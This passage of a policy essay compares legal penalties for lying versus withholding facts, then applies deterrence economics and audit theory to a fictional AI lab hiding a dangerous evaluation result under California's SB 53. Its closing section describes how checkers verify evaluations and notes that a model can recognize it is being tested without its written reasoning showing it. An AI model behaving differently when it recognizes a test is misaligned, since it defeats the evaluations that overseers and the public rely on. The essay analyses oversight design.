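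Damages are also measured the same way whether the company lied or kept quiet. Broadly, the buyer recovers the price paid, capped at the offering price, minus either what the shares were worth when the lawsuit began or what the buyer sold them for. Any defendant can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the lie or omission caused part of the fall in value.

*Panther Partners v. Ikanos* (2012) is an example involving a product defect. Ikanos, a chip maker, sold new shares in March 2006. Investors alleged that it already knew its two largest customers, which together provided 72% of its revenue, were finding defective chips. In its registration statement, Ikanos warned only that complex products often contain defects. A federal appeals court ruled that the investors had a plausible claim under Section 11 because securities rules required the company to disclose known uncertainties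 likely to affect its revenue. The investors did not have to show that Ikanos had said anything false about its chips.

Criminal law takes the same approach to registration statements. Section 24 of the Securities Act (*Penalties* in the U.S. Code) sets a maximum of five years in prison for wilfully making an untrue statement of material fact or wilfully omitting a required material fact.

But Section 11 applies only to registration statements, and investors have to show that they bought shares issued under the particular statement they are challenging. It covers a pure omission only if a rule required the missing fact to be disclosed. The heavy liability for silence therefore depends on the SEC's long, detailed rules about what a registration statement must contain.

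### Four people who owe $100,000 in tax

Civil tax penalties are easy to compare because nearly all are percentages of the unpaid tax. Suppose four people each owe $100,000 in income tax and pay none of it. The first files on time, but a careless mistake on her return makes it look as though she owes nothing. The second neglects to file. The third doesn't file because he wants to cheat. The fourth files on time and invents enough deductions to reduce the reported tax to zero.

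Under the U.S. Code, a careless filer owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment (section 6662, *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*), and a fraudulent filer owes 75% (section 6663, *Imposition of fraud penalty*, 2022). People who do not file ordinarily owe 5% of the tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25%, unless they had reasonable cause (section 6651, in *Additions to the Tax, Additional Amounts, and Assessable Penalties*). If the failure to file is fraudulent, the rate is 15% a month, up to 75%.

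| Taxpayer | Penalty after 1 month | After 3 months | After 5 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless filer | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Ordinary non-filer | $5,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Fraudulent non-filer | $15,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 |
| Fraudulent filer | $75,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

Under tax law, a person who fraudulently fails to file owes the same penalty as a person who files a fraudulent return once five months have passed. Between two people without bad intentions, the one who fails to file ends up paying slightly more than the one who files an inaccurate return. A fraudulent filer owes three times the penalty of an ordinary non-filer, but this doesn't show that tax law punishes lying more heavily than silence, because the two differ in intent as well as in whether they filed.

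Until the five months are up, a fraudulent non-filer faces a smaller penalty than a fraudulent filer, because the penalty for not filing grows each month while the full penalty for a fraudulent return applies at once.

The figures leave out interest and a separate charge for late payment, which can make the total higher for a non-filer than for someone who files a false return. If a non-filer eventually sends in a return, or the tax authority prepares one, section 6651 also adds 0.5% a month for late payment, up to a further 25%. The law reduces the filing penalty where the two charges overlap. After 50 months without payment, the ordinary non-filer would owe $47,500 in penalties and the fraudulent non-filer $97,500. The fraudulent filer would still owe $75,000 if he paid promptly once the authorities found the fraud and billed him, because the late-payment charge applies to unreported tax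 only if he fails to pay a bill for it.

All four cases concern a whole document that is either false or missing. Tax law has no separate penalty for a withheld fact. Taxpayers sign a declaration that their return is true, correct and *complete*. Somebody who signs it after deliberately leaving out a second income has therefore filed a false return, even if every number on the return is accurate.

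British tax law treats the two kinds of wrongdoing even more alike. The Finance Act 2007 sets penalties for inaccurate returns, and the Finance Act 2008 sets penalties for failing to notify the tax authority that one owes tax. In ordinary domestic cases, the maximum penalty under both Acts is 30% of the lost tax if the conduct was not deliberate, 70% if it was deliberate, and 100% if it was deliberate and concealed.

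The British scales differ slightly for the least blameworthy conduct, favouring the person who filed. Someone who took reasonable care over an inaccurate return owes no penalty, while someone who failed to notify owes one unless they had a reasonable excuse.

### When silence becomes tax evasion

Criminal tax law supports the usual claim better. Under section 7206 of the Internal Revenue Code, wilfully signing a return under penalty of perjury without believing that it is true on every material matter is a felony that carries up to three years in prison. Wilfully failing to file is a misdemeanor under section 7203, with up to one year. The most serious offence is attempted evasion, which carries up to five years under section 7201.

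The Supreme Court held in *Spies v. United States* (1943) that wilfully failing to file a return and pay tax is not enough for the felony of attempted evasion. Spies admitted that his income required him to file a return and pay tax, and that he had done neither. The trial judge let the jury convict him of the felony if it found that he had done this wilfully to evade the tax. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, reasoning that because Congress had made wilful failure to file or pay a misdemeanor, the felony must also require an affirmative act.

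The act does not have to be a lie. The Court's examples included keeping two sets of books, destroying records, hiding assets, and arranging one's affairs to avoid creating the usual records. It would accept any conduct likely to mislead or conceal. There was evidence that Spies had insisted on receiving some of his income in cash and had deposited it in relatives' names. A jury could have convicted him on that evidence, so the Court sent the case back for a new trial.

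After *Spies*, a person who files nothing and hides the money faces a longer maximum sentence than one who only files a false return. The most important distinction in criminal tax law is between leaving the authorities to find out and actively preventing them from finding out. If a law on safety reports made the same distinction, a lab that left a bad test result out of its report would commit the lesser offence, unless its managers had also deleted the logs or told the testers to discuss the result only by phone, which would make it the greater one.

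Tax law does not always punish false filings more heavily than missing ones. Businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000, partly because the reports help investigators trace criminal money. Under an exception in section 7203, wilfully failing to file one of these reports is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Yet section 7207 sets a maximum of only one year for wilfully giving the tax authority a document known to be false. An employer faces the same one-year maximum for wilfully giving an employee a false wage statement as for wilfully giving none.

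### How long the authorities can look back

Enforcement deadlines matter as well as penalties, because a violation that officials find too late may go unpunished. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitations on assessment and collection*, the tax authority normally has three years after a person files a return to assess more tax. It has six years if the person left out more than a quarter of their gross income, even by honest mistake, and no deadline if the return was fraudulent or never filed.

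The law does not treat fraudulent filers and non-filers quite equally, though. In *Badaracco v. Commissioner* (1984), a father and son who ran an electrical contracting business filed fraudulent returns for 1965 to 1969. In 1971, after grand juries demanded the firm's records, they filed honest amended returns and paid the basic tax. The tax authority asked for the fraud penalty in 1977. The father and son argued that the amended returns had started the three-year limitations period, so the demand came too late.

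The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the taxpayers by eight votes to one. It held that a fraudulent return gives the tax authority unlimited time to assess the tax, even if the taxpayer later files an honest amended return. The Court relied mainly on the wording of the statute but thought the rule also made practical sense. Someone who has committed fraud may have falsified or destroyed the underlying records, so an honest amended return doesn't necessarily make the case easier to investigate. Officials also have no special reason to trust a new return from a person who lied in the last one.

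The Badaraccos objected that the law was more lenient toward people who had fraudulently filed no return. The three-year clock starts when such a person finally files an honest one. The Court accepted that Congress had treated the two cases differently. Tax law is clearly harsher here on the person who files a false return, though both intended to cheat. The Court's point about records partly explains the difference, but a fraudulent non-filer may have destroyed records too.

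### Unreported spills and false emissions reports

Environmental law offers the strongest counterexample to the usual claim that false filings are punished more heavily than missing ones. Under section 309(c)(4) of the Clean Water Act, a person who knowingly makes a false material statement in a required document faces up to two years in prison. Under section 311(b)(5), a person in charge of a ship or facility must notify the government immediately on learning that it has spilled a harmful quantity of oil or a hazardous substance. Failing to do so carries up to five years in prison, more than the four-year maximum for a second false-statement conviction.

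After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the maximum prison term for failing to report a spill from one year to five. A spill spreads while it goes unreported, and crews can contain more of it if they arrive early. A false statement in a permit application can also do great harm, but usually more slowly.

The spill rule also addresses the objection that it forces people to report their own crimes. Prosecutors may not use the notification itself against the individual who made it, except in a case about perjury or a false statement. This protection does not extend to the company. An individual who fails to report a spill can face prison.

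The five-to-two comparison overstates the difference, because prosecutors can also charge a person who lies to federal officials about a spill under the general false-statements law, section 1001, which carries up to five years in prison. Even so, it would be hard to argue that Congress considered failing to report a spill the lesser offence.

Section 113(c)(2) of the Clean Air Act sets the same maximum sentence, two years in prison, for knowingly making a false material statement in a required document, omitting material information from it, concealing it, or failing to file it. The same maximum applies to knowingly failing to notify or report as the Act requires, and to knowingly tampering with a required emissions monitor or failing to install one.

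### Hazards that companies kept to themselves

The DuPont case is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer that hides a dangerous test result. DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the company had evidence in 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and it later found the chemical in drinking water near its factory in West Virginia. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires manufacturers to immediately give the EPA any information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. DuPont did not report these findings at the time.

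In December 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. Most of the case concerned information that DuPont had failed to report to the agency, rather than false statements. No form was visibly missing from the EPA's files, because a company has to report only when it learns of a risk.

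A record penalty can still be small for the company that pays it. DuPont's whole settlement was less than a thousandth of its sales that year, which exceeded $25 billion. The company had held some of its information for more than two decades. The present maximum penalty under the Act is $49,772 per day for each violation, or about $18 million for one fact withheld for a year.

American law requires manufacturers and importers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A knowing and wilful failure to do so can bring up to five years in prison. In 2021, companies belonging to Gree, a Chinese manufacturer, agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges over late reporting of dehumidifiers that could overheat and catch fire. The U.S. Department of Justice described the case as the first corporate criminal enforcement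 action under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

Prosecutors also charged two executives of Gree's American distributor, alleging that both men had known about the fires and kept selling the product for at least six months before reporting the defect. In 2023 a jury convicted them of failing to report but acquitted them of wire fraud. In 2025 a judge sentenced each man to more than three years in prison, and both appealed.

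The split verdict shows that a law against failing to report can produce a conviction even when a fraud charge fails, although most people would consider fraud the more serious offence. For fraud, prosecutors had to prove a scheme to deceive, while for the reporting offence they had to prove that the men knew about the hazard, knew that they had to report it, and wilfully did not.

### How far the usual claim holds

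Supporters of the claim can point to several differences. The maximum sentence for filing a false tax return is three times the maximum for failing to file one. A taxpayer who files a fraudulent return can never restart the limitations period for tax assessments. Some companies that fail to file securities reports pay a daily penalty that is negligible for a large business. Late filers under section 13(d) have paid little compared with what they may have gained.

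Nearly all these examples involve a missing document. Officials can see that it is missing and demand it, which is one reason to set a lower penalty. They may also have other ways to respond, such as revoking a company's registration, as the SEC does. Filers often fail to submit a document because they are disorganized, so a moderate penalty that rises with time makes sense as a way to get it filed.

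The claim is much weaker for facts that someone knows and withholds. Section 11, section 21B, the Clean Air Act and the declaration on a tax return all treat a withheld fact the same as a false one. Withholding a danger to the public, such as a spill or a dehumidifier that catches fire, carries a maximum of five years in prison, which equals or exceeds the maximum for many false filings. These laws punish missing documents lightly, but they often punish withholding a danger as heavily as lying.

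There are exceptions in both directions. A fraudulent non-filer pays as much as a fraudulent filer even though the return is visibly missing, so bad intent can remove the lower penalty for a missing document. DuPont received a modest penalty even though it had withheld information about a danger for years. These are only a few of the many American disclosure laws, and a different selection could show a somewhat different balance.

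Failing to report a danger brings a heavy penalty only where a law says what counts as a danger and who must report it. The spill rule, the chemical rule and the product rule all do this. *Macquarie* and *Safavian* suggest that without such a duty, silence will often go unpunished, however dangerous the withheld fact.

The fictional lab, which would lose $20 million by delaying its release, would face very different penalties depending on which law a legislature copied. Under a rule like the Exchange Act's daily forfeit, the lab could publish no safety report for a year and pay about $255,000. Under one like the spill rule, a manager who knew that the AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, and told nobody, could go to prison for five years.

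## Deterrence theory and the size of each penalty

A lab deciding whether to hide a bad result will compare the penalty with the $20 million it would save and consider how likely anyone is to find out. Economists usually analyse such choices with the model in Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. In this model, people break a law if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

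### Becker's condition for deterrence

Let *Y* be the gain from an offence, *p* the probability that the offender will have to pay a penalty, and *f* the size of the penalty. An offender who escapes keeps *Y*, and one who does not escape ends up with *Y* − *f*. The average result is

*p*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*Y* = *Y* − *pf*.

The offence stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty, *pf*, is at least *Y*, so the penalty *f* has to be at least *Y*/*p*. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which has an expected value of $100.

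The formula assumes that offenders are risk-neutral, caring only about the average outcome. To a risk-neutral company, a guaranteed $20 million penalty is no different from a one-in-ten chance of paying $200 million. People who dislike risk would find the second threat worse, and people who enjoy risk would find it milder. Becker noted that judges generally thought certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, but in his model this would be true only of offenders who like risk. Risk neutrality is a fairly reasonable assumption for a large company, whose shareholders can spread their money over many investments, but less reasonable for the manager who signs the report.

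Becker's formula gives the smallest penalty that removes the reason to offend. Another common formula is based on the harm. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that in the simplest case the best fine equals the harm divided by the probability of having to pay it. A factory then pollutes only if it gains more than everyone else loses. This makes sense for pollution, because society accepts some of it in return for the goods that factories produce. Deceptive safety reports have no obvious social benefit, so the gain is a better starting point for setting their penalties.

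### What the lab would have to pay

Suppose that regulators notice every missing report but catch and penalize only one lie in ten. The one-in-ten rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that regulators find withheld facts as rarely as lies, because a withheld fact leaves no visible gap.

| What the lab does | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to cancel a $20 million gain |
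|---|---|---|
| Publishes no report | 100% | $20 million |
| Denies the result | 10% | $200 million |
| Withholds the result | 10% | $200 million |

The penalty for the lie has to be ten times the penalty for the missing report because the lab is one-tenth as likely to pay it. The calculation doesn't depend on whether lying is morally worse, so deterrence theory doesn't support a lower penalty for the withheld fact than for the lie.

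The withheld fact might even need a higher penalty than the lie. Polinsky and Shavell calculate the chance of a penalty by multiplying the probability of discovery by the probability of proof. If regulators discover one lie in five and can prove half of those, the chance is 10%. With a withheld fact, they may also have to prove that the lab had a duty to report it. If that step cut the chance to 5%, the penalty would have to be $400 million.

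Older laws fit this pattern fairly well, since they mostly punish missing documents less severely than lies or withheld dangers. But this is an inference from the model and doesn't prove what legislators intended, since Congress may have just forgotten about the Exchange Act's daily forfeit.

The penalty amounts also fit deterrence theory less well than the pattern of penalties does. Elon Musk's filing was obviously late once he made it, yet the SEC settled for 1% of his alleged gain. An American who fraudulently avoids $100,000 in tax owes the tax plus a $75,000 penalty if caught. By Becker's arithmetic, these payments alone would deter the fraud only if the authorities caught at least 57% of the people who commit it.

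### If the detection rate is wrong

The $200 million figure depends heavily on the chance that regulators catch a lie, which nobody has measured. If they caught one lie in five, a $100 million penalty would be enough, and if they caught one in twenty, it would have to be $400 million. Environmental regulators have had this problem for decades. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that only about 3% of the pollution sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Officials had generally listed a source as compliant unless they could show that it wasn't.

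The lab doesn't know the detection rate either, so it will act on its own guess. If it thinks regulators catch one lie in fifty, it will treat a $200 million penalty as an expected cost of only $4 million, even if regulators actually catch one in ten and the true figure is $20 million.

Lying repeatedly is riskier than lying once. Stigler points out that if each offence has a probability *p* of conviction, someone who commits *n* offences has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of being convicted at least once. If regulators have a 10% chance of catching each false report, a developer that publishes ten has a 65% chance of being caught at least once. Regulators who catch one false report will probably reread the developer's other reports.

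A heavier penalty can also lower the chance of having to pay it. Heyes reviews models in which companies spend money on avoiding penalties as well as on obeying the law. A polluter might hire better lawyers, or buy the land around its plant to keep inspectors' sensors farther away. The larger the fine, the more such spending is worth. If the threat of a $200 million penalty led the lab to keep fewer records, and this cut the chance of a penalty to 5%, the expected penalty would fall to $10 million and lying would be profitable again. Becker adds that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if they think the punishment is too severe.

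These objections make $200 million a rough guide at best, but they don't much affect which penalty should be larger. As long as missing reports are much easier to notice than lies, a lie needs a much larger penalty.

### Reputation

In the formula, *f* stands for everything a lab would lose if regulators exposed its lie, including the fine and any lost business. If exposure would cost the lab $50 million in business, a $150 million fine would deter the lie as well as a $200 million fine would without that loss.

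Reputation can also discourage honesty. Customers may avoid a model after reading that it gives serious help with biological weapons, even if the developer reported this promptly and added safeguards. If an honest report would cost the lab $10 million in sales on top of the $20 million delay, the lab would gain $30 million by hiding the result, and the total cost of exposure would have to reach $300 million to deter it. A legislature that relies on reputation for part of the deterrent therefore needs to ask whether customers will punish deception more than they punish bad news.

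### Penalties that nobody can pay

Raising a penalty beyond what a company can pay adds no deterrence. For the smallest developers that SB 53 treats as large, $200 million would be nearly 40% of a year's revenue. If regulators caught only one lie in a hundred, the required penalty would be $2 billion, which such a developer probably could not pay. The legislature would then have to improve detection or find another kind of punishment.

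Some companies can also limit what they have to lose. Heyes describes evidence that large American companies have put their most environmentally risky work into subsidiaries with few assets. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, which makes its main duties harder to avoid this way, but that rule doesn't by itself make a parent company pay its subsidiary's penalty.

The problem is worse if the penalty has to match the harm. If hiding the result raises the chance of a $100 billion attack by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $100 million. With a 10% chance of a penalty, Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives a fine of $1 billion. For an attack that might kill millions of people, the formula would give a fine that no company could pay.

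A penalty can often still deter the lab, because the lab gains much less from lying than the harm that could result. A $200 million penalty removes the lab's reason to lie whether the attack would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. But it will not compensate the victims if the lab misjudges its chances and lies anyway. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, a legislature has good reason not to rely on fines alone. It could, for example, require an outside reviewer to check the results before release.

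### Managers who don't pay the fine

A fine on the company may not deter the employee who writes its reports. Suppose a manager can get a model released on time by lying in a report, which would earn her a $1 million bonus, but she would lose a job worth $3 million to her if the lie were discovered. With a 10% chance of discovery, her expected loss is $300,000, so lying is worthwhile for her even if the expected penalty makes it a bad choice for the company.

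A company that faces a large fine has reason to stop its employees from filing false reports, for example by paying bonuses late and cancelling them if a report proves false. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it often doesn't matter whether the law fines the company or the employee, because the two can shift the cost between them by contract. A company can promise to cover its manager's fines, or it can discipline her for fines it paid. But the choice does matter when the employee can't afford a penalty large enough to deter her. Most managers could not pay $20 million, let alone $200 million.

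Prison partly solves this problem because an employer can't serve an employee's sentence, though Heyes notes that the employer can still compensate the employee. That is one argument for the prison terms in securities and environmental law. But prison costs the public money, and a wrongful prison sentence does far more damage than a wrongful fine.

### A single cap for every violation

SB 53's penalty clause, now in the California Business and Professions Code (2025), sets the same $1 million cap for missing documents, false or misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow a framework. Within the cap, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

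If the lab expects to pay the maximum for one violation, publishing no report costs it $1 million, while denying the result costs it $100,000 on average. The cap deters neither violation, because the lab still comes out $19 million ahead if it publishes nothing and $19.9 million ahead if it lies. Lying is therefore the more profitable choice.

A legislature should care about this choice even when it can't stop the lab from breaking the law. Marginal deterrence means setting penalties so that someone who will offend anyway still has a reason to choose the lesser offence. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose his hand for stealing $5, and so might as well steal $5,000. In the lab's case, publishing nothing is the lesser offence, because officials can at least demand the missing report.

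If the penalty for a missing report stays at $1 million, the penalty for a lie has to exceed $10 million before the lab prefers to publish nothing. Changing the cap for both violations at once would not help, because a lie would still cost the lab a tenth as much on average as a missing report. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the higher cap, a missing report would have cost the lab $10 million and a lie $1 million on average, both less than a $20 million gain.

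An earlier California bill capped penalties at 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $200 million of computing, a first penalty could have reached $20 million. That would have been just enough to deter the lab from publishing nothing, but the expected penalty for a lie would still have been only $2 million.

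A legislature that can't raise the penalty for lying could instead lower the one for missing reports. With the cap for lies still at $1 million, the fictional lab would prefer publishing nothing to lying if the penalty for a missing report fell below $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell warn that such reductions can weaken deterrence overall. The reduction wouldn't weaken deterrence for the fictional lab, which would break the law either way. But another developer might skip its report to save $300,000 in staff time if the penalty were $100,000 rather than $1 million.

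Polinsky and Shavell find that some reduction can still be worthwhile when the penalty for the worse offence is already as high as it can go. Lowering the penalty for the lesser offence leads some people to commit it instead of the worse one, which is a clear improvement. It also leads some people who would otherwise have obeyed the law to commit the lesser offence. If the expected penalty equalled the harm before the reduction, the first of these people to offend gain about as much as the harm they cause, so society loses little at first. This argument counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society, which is hard to accept when the gain comes from hiding a danger.

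*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that the case for grading penalties by harm depends on the authorities detecting every kind of offence at the same rate. If they can instead direct their effort at particular offences, the best penalties are equal, because the authorities can make the worse offence riskier by looking harder for it.

Regulators can't make the expected penalty for lying in a safety report higher than the one for not filing just by detecting more lies, because they already notice every missing report. If the penalties are equal, even perfect detection would only make the two expected penalties equal. A legislature that wants lying to carry the higher expected penalty has to set a higher penalty for it.

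### Polluters who report on themselves

The calculations so far treat honesty as the absence of an offence. Many environmental laws create a harder problem. They require companies to report their own violations and then fine them for what they report, so a company has to decide both how much to pollute and how much to admit.

*Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford, 1987) models a risk-neutral company that is allowed to emit a set amount of pollution. The company is certain to pay a fine on any excess it reports. If it reports less than it emits, it may be caught, and it then owes the fine it avoided plus a separate penalty for under-reporting.

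In a simplified version of the model, the fine is $100 for each excess ton, and regulators catch 10% of unreported tons. Admitting a ton costs the company $100, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of paying both the $100 and a penalty for under-reporting. The company will be honest only if that penalty is at least $900 a ton, because otherwise hiding costs less on average. If the legislature doubles the fine for excess pollution to $200, the penalty for under-reporting must also double, to $1,800, or a company that used to report honestly will start to hide its excess.

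In Harford's full model too, raising the fine for admitted violations reduces pollution but tends to increase under-reporting. He leaves open whether a legislature can avoid this conflict by raising the penalty for under-reporting, since that depends on what limits that penalty. In the American laws he examined, the maximum fine was $25,000 a day for exceeding a pollution standard but only $10,000 for falsifying records, though individuals could also go to prison for either.

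He also found that if the fine is the same for every excess ton, a company that admits part of its excess will emit the same amount whatever the penalty for under-reporting. If the fine is $100, the company can always emit one more ton, report it and pay $100, so it cuts every ton that costs less than $100 to prevent. A heavier penalty for under-reporting makes its report more accurate but does not reduce its emissions. Stronger penalties for false safety reports could similarly produce more accurate reports without making any model safer, unless customers or officials act on the reports.

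*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) shows how a law can encourage confessions without encouraging violations. Someone who confesses is sure to pay a penalty, which is set equal to, or slightly below, the expected penalty for keeping quiet. Confessing is then at least as attractive as hiding, but breaking the law is no more attractive than before. The authorities also save money because they don't have to investigate people who have confessed.

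If a lab that hid a result faces a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty, its expected penalty is $20 million, so it could be allowed to confess and pay just under that amount. The payment would take almost all of the lab's gain, so planning to hide the result and confess later would bring little profit. Under a $1 million cap, the expected penalty for silence is only $100,000, and the lab would come forward voluntarily only if confessing cost less than that, including any lost sales. A low cap on penalties for hidden violations therefore leaves little room to reward labs for confessing.

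Heyes summarizes a 1993 model by Arun Malik in which inspections are sometimes wrong and punishment is costly. Under self-reporting, regulators need to inspect companies less often but have to punish them more often, since every admitted violation brings a penalty. Whether self-reporting is better overall depends on the relative costs of inspection and punishment.

**Lower fines can increase compliance.** In *Truth or Consequences*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) find that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for exceeding a pollution standard lead to more compliance, and the cheapest way to achieve a given level of pollution is to set that fine at zero. They wanted to explain why so many companies obey pollution standards when the expected penalties are low. In Connecticut, for example, Heyes reports that regulators penalized only about 21 of 800 known violations in an average year, with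 an average penalty of $221.

Heyes explains the mechanism with a pollution-control machine that sometimes stops working. A company that reports the failure has to repair the machine. Suppose the repair costs $50,000, and a company that hides the failure has a 10% chance of having to pay for the repair plus a $1 million penalty for concealment. Hiding the failure then costs $105,000 on average.

If there is no fine for the failure itself, reporting costs only the $50,000 repair, so the company reports the failure and fixes the machine. If the fine is $100,000, reporting costs $150,000, so the company hides the failure and the machine stays broken. Removing the fine doesn't give the company a reason to switch the machine off deliberately, because it would still have to report the shutdown and switch the machine back on, or risk the penalty for concealment.

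The result depends on the assumptions that the company knows whether its machine is working, the regulator can force a repair, and the penalty for concealment is large. Making reporting cheap would also achieve much less if the reported machines stayed broken.

SB 53 follows part of this advice. It doesn't fine a developer merely for reporting that a model is dangerous, but it can fine one that admits breaking its own framework. Suppose the lab discovers after release that it skipped a test its framework required, and running the test now would cost $300,000. If it admits this, it could pay up to $1 million on top of the cost of the test. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of paying the same two amounts, or $130,000 on average.

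Leniency toward a violation works only if the penalty for hiding it is high. Forgiving the violation would not by itself persuade the lab to admit it, because running the test would still cost more than keeping quiet. If the penalty for concealment were $10 million, keeping quiet would cost $1.03 million on average, and the lab would admit the violation as long as the fine for admitting it was below $730,000.

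### Companies that don't calculate

Real companies are sometimes less calculating than those in the models. Heyes notes that statistical studies typically predict some honest reporting even without enforcement, and that the character of top managers may partly explain this. *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling* (Friesen and Gangadharan, 2010) reports an experiment in which people did a production task where accidents could happen. Dishonesty was common, but people reported accidents more often when reporting was compulsory than when it was voluntary. Friesen and Gangadharan link the difference to lie aversion, a dislike of lying for its own sake.

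If lab managers have the same dislike, a clear duty to report a result will make some of them disclose it even when the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from hiding it. Financial penalties still matter, though. Shimshack and Ward (2002) studied water pollution, which American companies largely report themselves, and found that fines had a substantially larger effect on compliance than milder enforcement actions did. Heyes also discusses the possibility that coercion reduces people's willingness to do the right thing voluntarily, in which case a harsh penalty could lead some honest companies to start weighing the gains from lying against the expected penalty. With a $1 million cap and a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, a developer that does this can expect to profit from any lie that saves it more than $100,000.

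## The cost of checking whether a safety report is true

A regulator's chance of catching a lie depends partly on how much it spends looking for it. Properly checking a dangerous-capability evaluation takes money, access to the developer's systems and scarce specialists, so a regulator can rarely check everything. Economists study this problem as costly state verification, in which one side knows a fact that affects what it has to pay and the other side can discover that fact only at a cost.

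### Choosing which reports to check

The idea comes from Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). Suppose a lender can learn a borrower's profit only through an expensive inspection of the books. If the lender must decide in advance which claims will always trigger an inspection, the cheapest contract is a fixed repayment, with an inspection only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who pays in full has nothing to gain from lying about profits, so the lender doesn't need to inspect the books.

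Townsend noticed that random inspections could be cheaper still. Border and Sobel developed this idea in *Samurai Accountant* (1987), which studies an authority collecting money from people whose wealth it cannot see. In the best scheme, the poorer people claim to be, the more likely the authority is to audit them, and it never audits anyone who claims the highest possible wealth. Mookherjee and Png reached similar conclusions in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) for people who dislike risk, such as insurance customers reporting a loss. In both papers, the best scheme also rewards people who are audited and found honest, because this widens the gap between the payoffs from honesty and lying.

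A lab saves money by reporting that its model is safe. A regulator following this theory would rarely check a lab that admits its model gives serious help with biological weapons, and would spend its budget checking labs that deny it.

Suppose ten developers a year publish such a denial, and each would gain $20 million by lying. A thorough check costs $2 million and always exposes a lie. The cost of a check and the number of reports are invented. The regulator picks reports at random and can check them before or after the model's release.

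| Share of denials checked | Yearly cost of checks | Penalty needed, checking after release | Penalty needed, checking before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 million | $20 million | None |
| 50% | $10 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| 20% | $4 million | $100 million | $80 million |
| 10% | $2 million | $200 million | $180 million |

Heavier penalties therefore save money on audits. Checking before release also lowers the necessary penalty by $20 million, because a lab that is caught has to accept the delay and never collects its gain. Under a cap as low as SB 53's $1 million, the regulator could deter the fictional lab by checking just over 95% of denials before release, but no amount of checking after release would be enough.

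Checks are much less useful if they miss some lies. If checks exposed only half of the lies, even checking every denial before release would not deter the lab under the $1 million cap.

Effective audits are also hard to defend politically. If the audits work, developers stop lying and every audit finds an honest report. A legislature looking for savings will see an office that spends millions of dollars a year and never catches anyone. But if the legislature cuts the audits, developers have a reason to lie again. A law that fixes how often audits happen is therefore more convincing to developers than one that lets an official decide.

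### What it takes to check one evaluation

In Townsend's model, a lender learns the truth by inspecting the borrower's books. AI evaluations have no equivalent inspection, because a score depends on both the model and how it was tested. If a lab reports that its model scored 0.62 on a biology test with a warning threshold of 0.80, a different testing method might have produced a different score.

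The checker first has to find out which model produced the score. Developers keep adjusting a model until they release it, and they often test versions without safeguards, as Anthropic did for several of its biology scores. If the lab kept a copy of the version it tested, a digital fingerprint of the files can show whether that copy is the version the report describes.

To rerun a test, a checker needs the exact prompts, the tools the model could use, the limits on time and attempts, and the grading rules. A model that scores 0.62 from memory might do much better with a search engine and an hour to work. Scores also vary by chance, so a score of 0.66 on the rerun wouldn't show that the reported 0.62 was false.

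Even an identical score shows only that the lab described its test accurately. The model might have done better if the lab had tried harder to draw out its ability, so the checker has to find out what the lab tried and then attempt to beat the score. This is probably the most expensive step, since it takes people who know both biology and language models. If the checker reaches 0.85 with better prompts, the lab was wrong about the danger, but it may have reported in good faith. Only the lab's records or staff can show whether it had already seen a score like that.

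With raw transcripts, the full record of what the model wrote in each attempt, the checker can grade the answers again and see, for example, whether the lab counted refusals as wrong answers. Regrading a random sample takes fairly little work, but it covers only the runs that the lab hands over. To find discarded runs, the checker can compare the transcripts with logs of the lab's computing use and interview the testers separately. This would take even less work if the lab had to file a list of planned tests before starting, because the checker could then easily spot missing results by comparing the report with the list.

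Last, the checker searches the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test. Finding none proves little, because a model can recognize a test without its written reasoning showing it. The checker can also make the test look more like ordinary use and see whether the model behaves differently.

| What to establish | With public access | With the lab's records or staff |
|---|---|---|
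| Model version | Test the released model, with its safeguards on | Compare the stored test version with the released one |
| Prompts and tools | Repeat tests that the lab has published in full | Repeat the secret tests too |
| Effort to draw out the ability | Try to beat the reported score on the released model | See what the lab tried, and test without safeguards |
| Transcripts | Read the examples that the lab chose to publish | Regrade a random sample |
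| Discarded runs | Almost nothing | Check computing logs and interview testers |
| Recognition of the test | Look for signs in whatever reasoning the released model displays | Search the reasoning from the original runs |

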